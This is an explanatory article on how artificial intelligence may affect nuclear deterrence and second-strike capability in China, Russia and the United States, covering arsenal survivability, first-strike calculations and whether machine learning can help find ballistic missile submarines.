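# Artificial intelligence and nuclear deterrence in China, Russia and the United States

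## Second-strike capability, stability and the forces of the three powers

Nuclear deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening nuclear retaliation that would do the attacker more harm than it could hope to gain. China, Russia and the United States each practise it against the others. The threat works only if a state has second-strike capability, the ability to inflict unacceptable damage in return even after a nuclear attack on its own nuclear forces. Artificial intelligence (AI) may affect this capability by changing how easily one state can find another's missiles and submarines, and how leaders learn of an attack and respond. Governments publish little about AI in their nuclear systems, so claims about it are often inferred from what the technology can do elsewhere.

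### Why the reply counts for more than the stockpile

An attacker weighing a first strike cares less about how many warheads its enemy owns than about how many would land on its own territory afterwards. In simplified form:

warheads that arrive = N × s × c × d

The number of warheads that get through in a retaliatory strike is roughly N × s × c × d, where N is the number the attacked state has available, s the share that survives the attack, c the share of survivors whose crews still receive a valid order, and d the share that gets past missile defences. A state with 4,000 warheads of which 2 per cent survive has 80 left, while a state with 400 of which half survive has 200. Because the terms multiply, a submarine that escapes detection but never receives an order adds nothing to the total. The formula is crude because it uses averages, which hide the fact that losing one command post can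 cut off many weapons at once. It still shows how AI could weaken retaliation: better sensors would lower s, attacks on command networks would lower c, and better interceptors would lower d.

The attacker judges how many arriving warheads are enough to deter it, and the number may be small. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation puts the average load of one American ballistic missile submarine at 90 warheads, most with yields of 90 or 455 kilotons. The Hiroshima bomb yielded about 15 kilotons. A strike that destroyed every other American nuclear weapon but missed one submarine at sea would still leave dozens of the attacker's cities exposed to retaliation.

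Survivability, the likelihood that a weapon or command post remains usable after an attack, comes from several kinds of protection, which fail in different ways. The simplest is hardening. A missile silo is an underground tube of concrete and steel under a heavy lid. The attacker knows exactly where it is but must land a warhead close by to destroy it, and a planner who allows for misses and duds will probably aim two at each silo. Attacking the 400 loaded American silos would then take about 800 warheads. Each silo's missile carries one warhead, so the attacker would use two warheads to destroy one. Russia's SS-18, an old silo-based missile, can carry ten, so two attacking warheads might destroy ten. This makes its silo a more tempting target in a crisis and gives Russia more reason to fire early.

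Movement protects a mobile launcher, a vehicle that carries and fires a nuclear missile, by making the attacker's information about its location out of date. The launcher is much easier to destroy than a silo, but an intercontinental missile takes roughly half an hour to arrive, and the launcher can be somewhere else by then. This protection lasts only while the attacker cannot track the launcher, and a launcher parked in its garrison has hardly any.

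Submarines depend almost wholly on concealment. States also use it on land, even when an enemy knows where the silos are. *Strategic stability in a new era* (2025) raises the possibility that China will leave some of its new silos empty, so that an enemy has to attack all of them without knowing which hold missiles. Russia has deployed a laser called Peresvet with at least five divisions of mobile missiles. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), in *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026*, think one of its purposes may be to blind spy satellites while the launchers move.

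Redundancy is a safeguard in case one of these protections fails. In June 2025 Ukrainian drones attacked five Russian air bases and, by the count of Kristensen and colleagues, destroyed seven Tu-95 bombers, which are part of Russia's nuclear force. A bomber on a runway is neither hardened nor concealed. Russia's deterrent did not depend on those aircraft, because destroying its missiles on land and at sea would require different weapons and different intelligence. Command systems need redundancy for the same reason. At Yurya, Russia keeps three missile launchers that carry no warheads and are meant to transmit launch codes to the rest of the force if war cuts the ordinary links.

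### Attacking the deterrent, and the pressure to go first

Counterforce is attack on an opponent's nuclear forces, as opposed to its cities. Its most ambitious form is the disarming first strike, which is meant to leave the victim unable to retaliate. No state has ever launched one against a nuclear-armed opponent. Damage limitation has the lesser aim of reducing, but not eliminating, the harm that an opponent's retaliation could do. A government that does not want a war may still pursue it, for instance by building interceptors or tracking enemy submarines. Its opponent cannot easily tell damage limitation from preparation for a disarming strike, because the same sensors and missiles serve both. *Strategic stability in a new era* reviews work by Chinese analysts, some of whom see their country's nuclear build-up as a response to such American programmes, including missile defence, anti-submarine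 warfare and radar that could follow mobile launchers.

A state that doubts its weapons would survive an attack can adopt launch on warning, which means retaliating when sensors indicate an attack but before the warheads land. This protects even the most exposed missiles, since they leave their silos before the attacking warheads arrive. But leaders must act within minutes on sensor data, and a false alarm could start the war that the posture exists to prevent. Russia and the United States therefore look for confirmation by two independent methods before they authorise a launch, according to *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026). In practice, a satellite detects the heat of the rockets and a radar later detects the missiles themselves. The people and systems that detect an attack, inform leaders and transmit their orders make up nuclear command, control and communications, or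 NC3.

Strategic stability, in its narrow sense, is a situation in which no side feels pressure to strike first, even in a crisis. Suppose a leader expects to suffer 20 units of damage by striking first, because some of the enemy's weapons would survive and be fired back, and 100 units if the enemy strikes first. If the chance of an enemy strike is q, the expected damage from waiting is 100q. Striking first then looks better once q rises above one in five, and in a bad crisis a frightened government could easily believe that it has. If the enemy hid its weapons so well that striking first would still bring 90 units of damage, the leader would have to be more than 90% sure of an attack before striking first made sense, even on this narrow calculation. The enemy makes the same calculation and knows that the leader is making it, so both sides become more afraid when either side's weapons are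 vulnerable.

The American strategist Albert Wohlstetter argued as early as 1958 that this condition was hard to achieve, at a time when many people assumed that thermonuclear weapons alone had made war unlikely. The condition is also more limited than the word "stability" suggests. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, stresses that war remains possible in a strategically stable world, but should happen only when a government deliberately chooses to fight over interests it considers vital.

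In the broad sense, stability means that nuclear states do not go to war with each other at all. A war over Taiwan could break that condition while still meeting the narrow one, that neither side would gain by striking first with nuclear weapons. China and the United States could fight at sea and in the air around the island while each remained sure that enough of its nuclear weapons would survive anything the other could do. That confidence might even have made a conventional war look safer to start, but the war could still turn nuclear. *Strategic stability in a new era* cites a study by RAND, an American research organisation, which found only a narrow range of scenarios in which great powers could fight a long war without using nuclear weapons.

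Some definitions also require that states have little incentive to enlarge their arsenals. By that standard, *Strategic stability in a new era* treats China's expansion as a sign that the present situation is unstable. The inference is weaker under the narrow definition. If a state with an exposed force builds weapons that are harder to destroy, its rivals have less to gain from attacking and it has less reason to fire early. If it builds missiles that survive only if they are launched before an attack hits them, the pressure to fire early may grow. From here on, "strategic stability" has the narrow sense, because better sensors and faster decisions would affect stability in that sense most directly.

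### The three arsenals in 2026

China has never disclosed the size of its arsenal, and Russia stopped sharing detailed data in 2023, so the public figures are outside researchers' estimates, based on satellite images, official statements and production records. The table draws mainly on Kristensen and Korda's January 2026 figures for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. The split of Russian missiles between silos and vehicles comes from adding up the entries in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026). "Deployed" means on missiles or at bases with operational forces, and the launcher rows count only intercontinental missiles.

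| | United States | Russia | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warheads in the military stockpile | 3,700 | 4,400 | 620 |
| Of these, deployed | 1,770 | 1,796 | perhaps 34 |
| Silo launchers | 400 | 126 | 343, not all loaded |
| Mobile launchers | none | 198 | 132 |
| Ballistic missile submarines | 14 | 13 | 6 |
| Warheads on a typical armed submarine | about 90 | about 64 | about 12 |
| Nuclear-capable bombers | 65 | 60 | 20 |
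| Main reliance for survival (inferred) | submarines | mobile launchers and submarines | mobile launchers, with growing use of silos and early warning |

The last row is a judgement based on the makeup of each force, and no government has put it quite that way. The judgement is fairly safe for the United States, because submarines carry about 970 of its roughly 1,670 deployed strategic warheads and it has no mobile land-based missiles. Its silos contribute mainly through the number of warheads an attacker would have to use against them. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *United States of America* profile counts another 50 silos that are empty but ready to load.

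Russia spreads its risk more evenly. Its mobile missiles can carry up to 558 warheads, about half the capacity of its whole land-based missile force, and eleven armed submarines hold about 704 more. *Current status*, a separate count from January 2026, gives a total of about 1,530 deployed strategic warheads. The two totals differ partly because the higher one includes some 200 weapons stored at bomber bases. The counts also differ on silos (112 against 126) but agree on 198 mobile launchers, which matter more for survival.

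China now has more launchers for intercontinental missiles than Russia or the United States, but far fewer warheads to put on them. Kristensen and Korda assign 150 warheads to the 320 silos in its new missile fields, and the US Defense Department has assessed that China has loaded missiles into more than 100 of them. China also has about 300 mobile launchers for the DF-26, a missile with a range of some 4,000 kilometres, and perhaps a third of them have a nuclear role. In peacetime it stores nearly all its warheads separately from the missiles. This lowers the risk of accident or unauthorised use, but it also means that a surprise attack on the storage sites could matter as much as one on the launchers. A Chinese missile submarine carries twelve missiles with one warhead each, so one that escapes detection preserves about a seventh as many warheads for retaliation as an American one does.

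No treaty now limits any of these forces. New START, the 2010 agreement that capped American and Russian deployed strategic warheads at 1,550 each, expired in early February 2026. President Vladimir Putin had offered in September 2025 to keep to its central limits for another year, but Washington rejected the offer after the treaty lapsed, calling New START a "bad deal". Moscow has indicated that it will stay within the limits for now. According to *Nuclear Weapons Without Limits* (Knox, 2026), this is the first time since 1972 that the two countries have had no limits on their strategic weapons.

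Either side could quickly deploy more warheads by loading stored ones onto existing missiles. Kristensen and colleagues estimate that Russia could raise its deployed total by up to 60 per cent, arming bombers within hours or days, submarines over months and land-based missiles over several years. This would raise N in the formula but not s, because the warheads would sit in the same silos and submarines as before. Each silo or submarine would be a more valuable target, and the other side would have more warheads to aim at it. The end of the treaty also stopped the data exchanges that let both governments and outside researchers check their estimates against declared numbers.

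China was never a party to New START, and its arsenal has more than doubled since 2019, as Zhang (2026) notes in *China's Nuclear Buildup*. The Pentagon expects it to exceed 1,000 warheads by 2030. The estimated stockpile rose by about 20 warheads in 2025, but reaching 1,000 by the start of 2030 would take about 95 a year. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, consider the projection feasible because China probably has enough plutonium and enriched uranium for about 1,000 warheads, but they observe that it appears simply to extend the growth rate of 2019 to 2023. Earlier American forecasts were too high. A 1999 intelligence study projected more than 460 Chinese warheads by 2020, but the Pentagon's own estimate for that year was in the low 200s. Even 1,500 warheads, which the Pentagon once projected for 2035 but no longer includes in its reports, would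 be less than half the present American stockpile. China's second-strike capability depends more on how many of the new weapons could survive an attack than on how many it builds.

### The kinds of AI at issue

"AI" covers several technologies, and an argument that holds for one may fail for another. The oldest is rule-based automation, software that follows if-then instructions written by people. Horowitz notes that many parts of the nuclear infrastructure have been automated since the 1960s. In the United States, a person had to initiate an emergency launch message, which machines then carried to commanders in the field. The Soviet Union built a more far-reaching system, Perimeter, whose exact workings remain in dispute. Few people would call such software AI today, partly because people tend to stop using the label once a technique becomes routine.

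The current debate is mostly about machine learning, in which software learns patterns from data instead of following rules written by hand. Its most direct military use is classification. A program trained on labelled satellite pictures estimates whether a shape is a missile launcher or a lorry, and similar programs classify sonar recordings, radar returns or the infrared glow of a rocket. The output is usually a label and a degree of confidence. Accuracy depends heavily on the training examples. Photographs of lorries are plentiful, but there has never been a large nuclear missile attack, so developers of an early-warning classifier would have to train it largely on simulations. Nobody could be sure how it would behave if a real attack or an unusual natural event did not resemble those simulations.

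Data fusion combines many such outputs. One satellite pass may show a launcher leaving its base, a radio intercept may place it near a certain road, and a drone may catch it an hour later. Software that links the three could give an attacker a track that no single sensor provides. This use matters most for mobile missiles, which rely on gaps between sightings to survive. Fusion can also compound errors if several inputs rest on the same mistaken assumption or the same decoy.

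Autonomous vehicles steer themselves with little or no human direction. Most proposals are for aircraft and underwater craft that carry sensors, which appeal because of their endurance and low cost. A few are for vehicles that carry the weapons themselves. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo of intercontinental range, and tested it in October 2025, though Kristensen and colleagues did not believe it was operational by March 2026. A vehicle's battery or reactor and its radio link may limit it well before its software does.

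Language models, the systems behind chatbots, learn from very large amounts of text and produce text. They could help commanders and their staffs by summarising intelligence, drafting options or answering questions under time pressure, rather than by locating submarines. The danger is that a fluent but mistaken answer could shape a decision that people still formally make.

Little has been documented about how far AI has entered nuclear systems. Kristensen and Korda consider it clear that machine learning already helps to develop and operate many NC3 systems. They describe the common view of its role as an assumption. In that view, machine learning is used mainly for support work, such as predicting when equipment will need repair, running training simulators and routine monitoring, and has not been used for launch authority, targeting or advice in a crisis.

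## What a disarming first strike would have to achieve

Two states are mutually vulnerable when both have second-strike capability. The argument that AI could end this condition has four premises:

1. A state can retaliate only if its enemy cannot find all its weapons, cut them off from their orders or stop the warheads they fire.
2. AI will remove these protections.
3. It will remove them faster than the threatened state can restore them.
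4. A leader will trust the result enough to attack, or to threaten to.

Hardly anyone disputes the first premise. The others are harder to establish, and many versions of the argument are weaker than it requires. For instance, *Against racing to AGI* (2025) says that a state that knew where its opponent's weapons were could attack with a much lower risk of retaliation, but that risk may still be far too high.

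### The case that arsenals are easier to destroy

The modern source of the argument is *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017), by the American political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press. They argued that weapons are becoming accurate enough to destroy hardened targets and sensors are getting better at finding hidden ones, while cuts since the Cold War have left fewer weapons to destroy.

*Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, a policy brief from International Security, estimates that a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9% chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and has about a 90% chance today. At 90%, firing one warhead at each of 200 silos would leave about 20 intact, and firing two at each would leave about two. Firing three at each would have about an 82% chance of destroying all 200, provided that each warhead succeeds or fails independently.

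Attackers could not previously plan on using three warheads per silo, because a warhead that missed would still explode and could destroy the ones behind it, a problem known as fratricide. An accurate warhead either destroys the silo or fails to arrive, and neither outcome destroys a warhead that is still needed. Accuracy also allows smaller explosions. The destructive radius grows only with the cube root of the yield, so halving the typical miss distance lets a warhead with an eighth of the yield do the same job (Press 2023, *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*).

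These gains came from better guidance instruments and fuses and did not require AI. AI matters to the other half of the argument, where software sorts huge volumes of images and signals to find what a state has hidden. The evidence for that half is thinner. Ludvik (2017), in *Article Review 88*, notes that Lieber and Press mapped how well sensors could cover North Korea's roads but conceded in a footnote that the result does not apply to countries as large as Russia or China. Their submarine evidence dates from the Cold War because current data are secret. Their best-supported claim therefore concerns silos, but all three powers rely mainly on mobile weapons.

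Even the silo figures depend on who is attacking. War on the Rocks' *Launch Under Attack* simulated Russian strikes on the 400 American silos, using assumptions that favored the attacker: no Russian missile failed and fratricide never occurred. The smallest attack left about 205 missiles and the largest about 102, not counting those on submarines. Lieber and Press (2016), in *The New Era of Nuclear Weapons, Deterrence, and Conflict*, recall that a model they ran in 2006 suggested an American strike could destroy even Russia's large arsenal. They think powerful states can still build survivable forces, but weaker states with small arsenals will struggle to do so.

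### Three routes, and the doubts about each

In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, which publishes research and interviews on global risks, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, set out the sceptical case. They describe three ways to defeat a second strike: destroy the weapons, disable the command network, or intercept whatever the enemy fires. These correspond to the terms s, c and d in the formula for arriving warheads.

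To destroy an enemy's nuclear weapons, an attacker would have to find every submarine and mobile launcher at the same moment, while the enemy does all it can to hide them. AI could narrow the search, but the defender has cheap countermeasures, such as netting over roads, decoy vehicles and faster launchers. An attack on the command network might fail even if the attacker knew exactly where the command bunkers were, because some lie about 700 metres underground. Winter-Levy and Lalwani find cyberattacks on the network hardest to assess. Even if one worked, a British submarine commander who concluded that the country had been destroyed could still open a sealed letter from the prime minister, which may contain an order to retaliate. Missile defences can be countered with decoys, which usually cost much less than interceptors. Even if the shield were perfect, the other state could try to deliver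 its weapons by sea or smuggle them in.

An attacker could combine several routes. A cyberattack that delayed the enemy's orders by an hour might give the attacker time to hunt down more launchers, and Press thinks improved defences could "mop up" the few weapons that survive an accurate strike. But combining routes creates a timing problem. Press notes that hunting mobile weapons may take long enough to warn the rest of the force. Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated New START for the United States, expects concealment to fail eventually, but in *The Standstill Conundrum* (2021) she calls it far-fetched that dispersed forces could all fire together in a perfectly timed strike.

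### How close to perfect the attack must be

Suppose a state has N hidden launchers and an attacker destroys each with probability p. If the outcomes are independent, meaning that the survival of one launcher does not affect the odds for the others, the chance of destroying all of them is p to the power N. With p = 0.95 and N = 50, the attack would destroy 95% of the launchers on average but would have only about an 8% chance of destroying them all. For 100 launchers, a 90% chance of complete success requires p of about 0.999. China and Russia each have more than 100 mobile launchers for intercontinental missiles.

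A value of 0.95 is plausible for silos. Press calculates that two warheads from American land-based missiles had a 79% chance of destroying a Russian silo in 1985 and have about a 96% chance now. Nobody outside government can give a comparable figure for mobile launchers or submarines.

Missile defence improves the attacker's odds. If i is the chance that defences stop the missile from a surviving launcher, and each missile carries one warhead, the chance that nothing arrives becomes [1 − (1 − p)(1 − i)] to the power N. With p held at 0.95:

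| Share of surviving missiles intercepted | Chance nothing arrives, 50 launchers | Chance nothing arrives, 100 launchers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 0.6% |
| Half | 28% | 8% |
| Nine in ten | 78% | 61% |

A defence that would be useless against a full attack could therefore matter a great deal against the few missiles that survive a first strike. The benefit shrinks quickly if those missiles carry several warheads, as many Russian ones can. If each missile carries four, a defence that stops each warhead half the time will stop all four only once in sixteen attempts. Against 50 such launchers, it raises the attacker's chance of avoiding a retaliatory hit from 8% to about 9%.

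All these figures rest on a weak assumption, that the attacks on different launchers succeed or fail independently. An attacker with p = 0.999 against 50 launchers has a 95% chance of complete success. Suppose there is also a 20% chance that the defender has found a flaw in the tracking software, perhaps a kind of decoy it cannot recognise, and that the whole attack fails as a result. The chance of success then falls to 76%, and no improvement in p can raise it above 80%. Firing more warheads would not help if they were all aimed at the wrong places. AI may make such failures more likely, since a single program that analyses every image can repeat the same mistake across the whole target list.

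A shared cause can also favour the attacker. Suppose there is a 95% chance that the attacker has broken the enemy's method of concealment, and that it can destroy all 50 launchers if it has and none if it has not. Each launcher still faces a 95% chance of destruction, as before, but the chance of destroying all 50 is now also 95%. Press worries that submarines are "fail-deadly", meaning that a breakthrough could make the safest part of a force the most exposed without its owner noticing. Spreading weapons across submarines, trucks and silos guards against this, since one discovery is unlikely to expose all three.

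### Whether the defender can keep up

Winter-Levy and Lalwani think much depends on how fast AI progress turns into military advantage and how fast the threatened state adapts. They think the defender is favoured because it only has to keep the attacker unsure, which does not require equally good technology. AI can also help the defender create that uncertainty. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* reports the view of the RAND researcher Edward Geist that AI may improve deception and so act as a "fog of war machine". Fetter and Sankaran (2024), in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, add that large constellations of small satellites could replace the few big ones that now carry nuclear orders and warn of attack, which would make command networks harder to break.

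From the 1960s to the 1980s the Soviet Union was slow to make its submarines quieter, and Press writes that for some of that time the United States was following every one of them at sea. Moscow often did not know which side had the advantage. AI could make such ignorance more common. Rivals can see a state build thousands of interceptors or fill the sea with sensors, but if it only gets better at analysing data it already collects, they may see nothing to respond to.

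Gottemoeller expects a more even outcome, in which all the major nuclear powers lose concealment within 20 to 25 years of her writing. Every force would be exposed, but no state would gain a lasting advantage. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) addresses a sudden and very large lead in AI, which would give rivals much less time to adapt.

### Confidence that nobody can test

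A simple calculation in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) shows how sure a leader would have to be. Let V be the value of a successful strike, D the damage from retaliation if it fails, I the cost of making the attack and π the probability of success. The strike breaks even when

V = [(1 − π)D + I] / π

If we leave out I for simplicity, the prize must be worth more than eleven times the damage when π = 8%, but only a ninth of the damage when π = 90%. If D is the loss of dozens of cities, it is hard to think of any peacetime prize worth even a ninth of that.

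The leader would also have to believe the estimate of π. To be 95% confident that p is at least 0.999, an attacker would need about 3,000 independent trials without a miss. It cannot run them, because a practice attack on the real target would be an act of war, and even planting test software in the enemy's command network could look like the start of an attack. Simulations depend on knowledge of systems that the enemy keeps secret. Lalwani imagines advisers telling a president that AI has located all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty. To believe them, the president would also have to believe that every countermeasure against the system had failed.

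This doubt predates AI. *The Uncertainties of a Preemptive Nuclear Attack* (Bunn and Tsipis, 1983) examined what an attacker could not know in advance, at a time when many Americans feared that their missile silos were vulnerable. Scientific American, which published the article, summarised it as suggesting that this vulnerability was exaggerated. Stanley Sienkiewicz argued more generally that strategic analysts must assume values for many unknowns to make a problem calculable, but that political leaders deciding whether to use nuclear weapons may not be able to make the same assumptions.

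Parts of the attack can be practised, however. The United States rehearsed tracking for decades by following Soviet submarines on peacetime patrols, and Press thinks it is probably doing something similar today. A long record of never losing a target would be real evidence, but it would not show what happens when the enemy uses decoys and tactics it has saved for war, or whether hundreds of weapons would arrive on time.

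Analysts disagree about how much retaliation is enough to deter. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green argue in *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) that even a low probability of one weapon surviving could be sufficient. Press calls people who reason this way optimists. Pessimists reply that deterrence has to work against an enraged or desperate enemy in the middle of a war. Press observes that nearly all nuclear states have sided with the pessimists when designing their forces.

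The historical record is consistent with the optimists' view but does not prove it. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union while it alone had nuclear weapons. Stronger states have since considered disarming strikes on small nuclear arsenals, but Ludvik finds that no such crisis led to a strike. He attributes much of this restraint to conventional forces, alliances, norms and geography, so fear of a few surviving warheads may not have been decisive.

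### Striking to suffer less

The break-even formula assumes that a leader who waits loses nothing. In a severe crisis that may be false. If the leader expects a loss of W from waiting, which was 100q in the earlier example of a crisis, the condition becomes

V = [(1 − π)D + I − W] / π

Once W exceeds the expected loss from attacking, the required prize drops below zero, and the leader would strike even with no prize, to suffer less.

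This is the logic of damage limitation, which Winter-Levy and Lalwani describe as long-standing American policy with limited support among academics. Its defenders see an enormous difference between losing two cities and losing twenty. By their standard, the attack on 50 launchers looks more effective, because although it has only an 8% chance of destroying them all, it has about a 96% chance of leaving five or fewer. Better tracking that raised p from 0.70 to 0.95 would cut the average number of survivors from 15 to 2.5. This would fall far short of a disarming capability, but it could change what a frightened government decides.

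Lieber and Press think a state that is losing a conventional war to a superpower may use nuclear weapons to force a halt, because its leaders expect prison or death if they lose. An opponent that expects this has a reason to strike the weapons first. In such extreme circumstances, they wrote in 2017, "the temptation to launch a disarming strike may be powerful".

But the case for striking depends on W, which a leader has to estimate by judging the enemy's intentions in the middle of a crisis. That judgment is no easier to test than π, and if it is wrong, the strike starts a nuclear war that would not otherwise have happened. The averages also do not show the risk of a shared flaw, which could leave most of the 50 launchers intact and give their crews strong reason to fire.

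## Whether AI can find ballistic missile submarines

AI can help find missile submarines only by interpreting sensor data, so its value depends on the signals a submarine gives off and how far they travel. Public research suggests that AI is somewhat improving sonar, which detects objects by sound. This could make Chinese and Russian submarines easier to find in the seas near their bases, but the improvement is far too small to expose the American fleet in the open ocean.

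### What a submerged submarine gives away

A nuclear submarine makes noise because its reactor drives machinery and a propeller. Its steel hull, up to 170 metres long, also distorts the earth's magnetic field, creates weak electric fields and leaves a wake that can disturb the surface. The reactor emits antineutrinos, particles that are hard to detect because they pass through almost all matter. An early study by JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, was rather negative about using them to find submarines. *Locating nuclear-powered submarines with antineutrinos* (2026) revisits the idea because detectors have improved.

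Most of these signals fade close to the hull. Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, a study of the Chinese, Russian and American fleets, puts the detection range at tens of metres for electric fields and about a kilometre for the magnetic field. Seawater absorbs radar waves within centimetres and light within a few hundred metres at most. Sound travels much further, especially at low frequencies. Water absorbs roughly 1 decibel per kilometre from a sound at 10,000 hertz, but only about a thousandth of that at 100 hertz, a typical pitch for the hum of machinery. (Decibels are a logarithmic scale, on which 10 decibels means ten times the power and 3 decibels about twice.)

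A listener detects a submarine when its sound stands out enough from the noise of waves, ships and animals. In decibels, the condition is roughly

S − P + G − N ≥ T

where S is the loudness of the submarine, P the loss on the way to the listener, G the gain from large arrays of microphones and clever processing, N the background noise, and T the margin the listener demands before reporting a contact. If S is 120, G is 20, N is 70 and T is 10, the sound can lose 60 decibels and still be detected. When sound spreads evenly in all directions, it loses that much in one kilometre, and each further 6 decibels of loss doubles the distance. Software that added 6 decibels to G would therefore double the range, and a submarine that became 6 decibels quieter would cancel the gain.

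Sound travels less predictably in real seas than under the simple rule above. Layers of deep water can trap low-frequency sound and carry it for hundreds of kilometres, while a shallow seabed may absorb it. Stefanick reports that noise in the deep South China Sea can vary by a factor of 100 between winter and summer, which under that rule changes the detection range tenfold. Shipping has recently raised noise in the Barents Sea, where Russian submarines patrol, by about 10 decibels a decade, enough to cut the range by two-thirds. *Climate Change and Military Power* (2024) finds that warming water will also shorten detection ranges in most of the areas it examines.

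All this concerns passive sonar, which only listens. Active sonar sends out a pulse of sound and listens for the echo, so it can find a silent target. But the target can usually hear the pulse from much further away than the sender can hear the echo, which gives it a chance to escape.

### From a faint sound to a target

After detecting a submarine, an attacker must localise it, which is difficult because passive sonar gives its direction but not its distance. The attacker must then identify the submarine, and Finabel (2026), an organisation of European armies, notes that passive sonar cannot reliably tell missile submarines from non-nuclear ones. The attacker must also track the submarine for as long as it might want to strike, perhaps for months. A submarine moving at 9 kilometres an hour can travel more than 4 kilometres in the half hour that an intercontinental missile needs to arrive,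 so the attacker would probably need a weapon already nearby.

False alarms can ruin a search at any stage. Stefanick explains that sensors searching an ocean make thousands or millions of decisions an hour about whether a signal is a target. At a million decisions an hour, an error rate of one in a million would produce 24 false contacts a day. Tracking software links contacts together, and a few false ones can line up into a track that looks like a real one. Raising the detection threshold, T, removes many false contacts but also discards faint signals from real submarines. Past a certain density of false alarms, which differs between systems, a tracking program can lose its targets even with unlimited computing power. Better AI could make fuller use of the data, but it could not recover information that never reached the sensor.

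Searching is slow even without false alarms. Stefanick imagines ten American attack submarines, which hunt ships and other submarines, looking for five missile submarines in 3 million square kilometres, about the size of either the Russian or the Chinese patrol area. Each hunter moves at 10 kilometres an hour and detects everything within 10 kilometres. Sweeping the whole area once takes 63 days. Because the targets move, some will slip into water already searched, and the chance of having found any one of them after t days is about

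1 − e^(−t/63)

The chance of having found any given target reaches 95% only after about 180 days, when the chance of having found all five is 77%. After 60 days, the chance of having found all five is about 10%. The example favours the hunters because they know which part of the area each target patrols and nobody interferes with them.

### Following submarines from port

A navy can avoid most of this search by waiting outside a port and following each submarine as it leaves. The United States tracked Soviet missile submarines this way in the Cold War, using attack submarines quiet enough to trail them unheard. Admiral David Jeremiah, a former commander of the Pacific Fleet, recalled that the US Navy could "do a body count and know exactly where they were". In 1986 the United States announced that it would attack Soviet missile submarines from the start of a war.

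Concealment at sea has therefore failed before for a superpower that relied on it, but only on the Soviet side. American intelligence judged that the Soviet navy probably saw trailing Western missile submarines as a "risky and unworkable scheme". Even at its height, the American advantage at sea did not make a disarming first strike possible, because the Soviet Union also had about 1,400 missile silos.

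The advantage depended on being quieter than the target and able to move faster without being heard. Stefanick thinks the United States is very unlikely to regain it against Russia or China, whose submarines have become quieter. The United States also has fewer attack submarines, 50 in 2022 compared with 96 in 1985. Nuclear submarines now hear one another so poorly that they occasionally collide, as a British and a French missile submarine did in the Atlantic in 2009.

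There could still be another period when submarines are easier to find. According to a 2016 conference report from British Pugwash, a group concerned with the dangers of nuclear weapons, a navy can make only a handful of major changes to a submarine after building it, while detection technology may go through dozens or even hundreds of versions in the same period. Software is the easiest part to revise, so AI is an obvious place to look for a breakthrough.

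### What machine learning adds to sonar

In *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”*, Sanchez (2026) made order-of-magnitude estimates for each of the technologies most often said to threaten missile submarines: quantum sensors, sensors in space, laser detection, advanced acoustic sensors and AI. Such estimates can distinguish a sensor that needs to be twice as good from one that needs to be a thousand times better. He found that only AI applied to passive sonar offered a real improvement.

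The seminar summary *Assessing the SSBN Detection Capabilities of Emerging Technologies* gives Sanchez's reasons for rejecting the others (SSBN is the US Navy's abbreviation for a ballistic missile submarine). Quantum and advanced acoustic sensors do not address the problems that limit detection today. A more sensitive microphone, for example, also picks up more of the sea's noise. Lasers and space-based sensors would require advances far beyond what he considers plausible in the foreseeable future.

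AI addresses a present limit, because a program trained on recordings can learn to recognise patterns that older methods miss. This raises G in the sonar formula, or allows a lower T for the same number of false alarms. Sanchez bases his estimate of the likely gain on the results of such programs in unclassified research, and calls the advance "evolutionary rather than revolutionary". He thinks a threat to missile submarines is highly unlikely to emerge in the coming decades.

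Even an incremental improvement in sonar could matter in a small enough sea. Suppose, for illustration, that AI added 3 decibels to the sonar in Stefanick's example. The hunters' chance of finding all five submarines within 60 days would rise from about 10% to about 23%. With 6 decibels, which doubles the range, it would reach about 45%. If the ocean were ten times as large, the same hunters would have less than one chance in 5,000, even with the doubled range.

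Even these gains face several obstacles. Fitzsimmons (2026), in *A comprehensive examination of the current AI landscape in ocean sciences*, finds that civilian researchers have sparse and biased observations for training their models, and that the models often work poorly in new places. Sonar programs probably have the same difficulty, since sound behaves differently from one sea to the next. Stefanick writes that published detectors based on neural networks, the layered programs behind most modern AI, still get worse as the signal weakens relative to the noise. The most successful detectors combine neural networks with knowledge of ocean physics.

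The main reason to doubt Sanchez's verdict is secrecy. A navy with decades of recordings of real submarines could train better programs than any university. At a large Pacific exercise in 2026, the US Navy tested AI-powered sonar for targeting submarines (Peck 2026, *US Navy tests AI-powered submarine hunter*). But secret programs can also help missile submarines avoid being found. A missile submarine can use the same software to hear a pursuer, and a state that listens to its own coastal waters all year will have better training data for those waters than a foreign navy.

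### Many sensors at once

Predictions that the oceans will become transparent usually rely on a combination of sensors. City St George's, a London university, describes a technique that uses the optical fibres in ordinary seabed internet cables as microphones, which could in principle detect a submarine crossing an ocean. Cheap drone ships carrying sonar and magnetic sensors would cover the gaps, and AI would merge the results. Fetter and Sankaran also think a combination of new technologies could allow persistent tracking of submarines. Graham and Singer write in *China's burgeoning undersea sensor net aims to turn the ocean transparent* that China is building a five-layer sensor network, from seabed to space, across the western Pacific.

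Fusing data from several sensors reduces false alarms. If two independent sensors each report a false contact in one place out of a thousand, both will do so in only one place out of a million. But if each also misses half the real submarines, counting only the contacts that both report means missing three-quarters. Software can avoid much of this loss by combining the raw data before classifying anything as a contact, which works better for faint signals. However, the sensors must then send far more data, and underwater communication is slow, short in range and easy to overhear.

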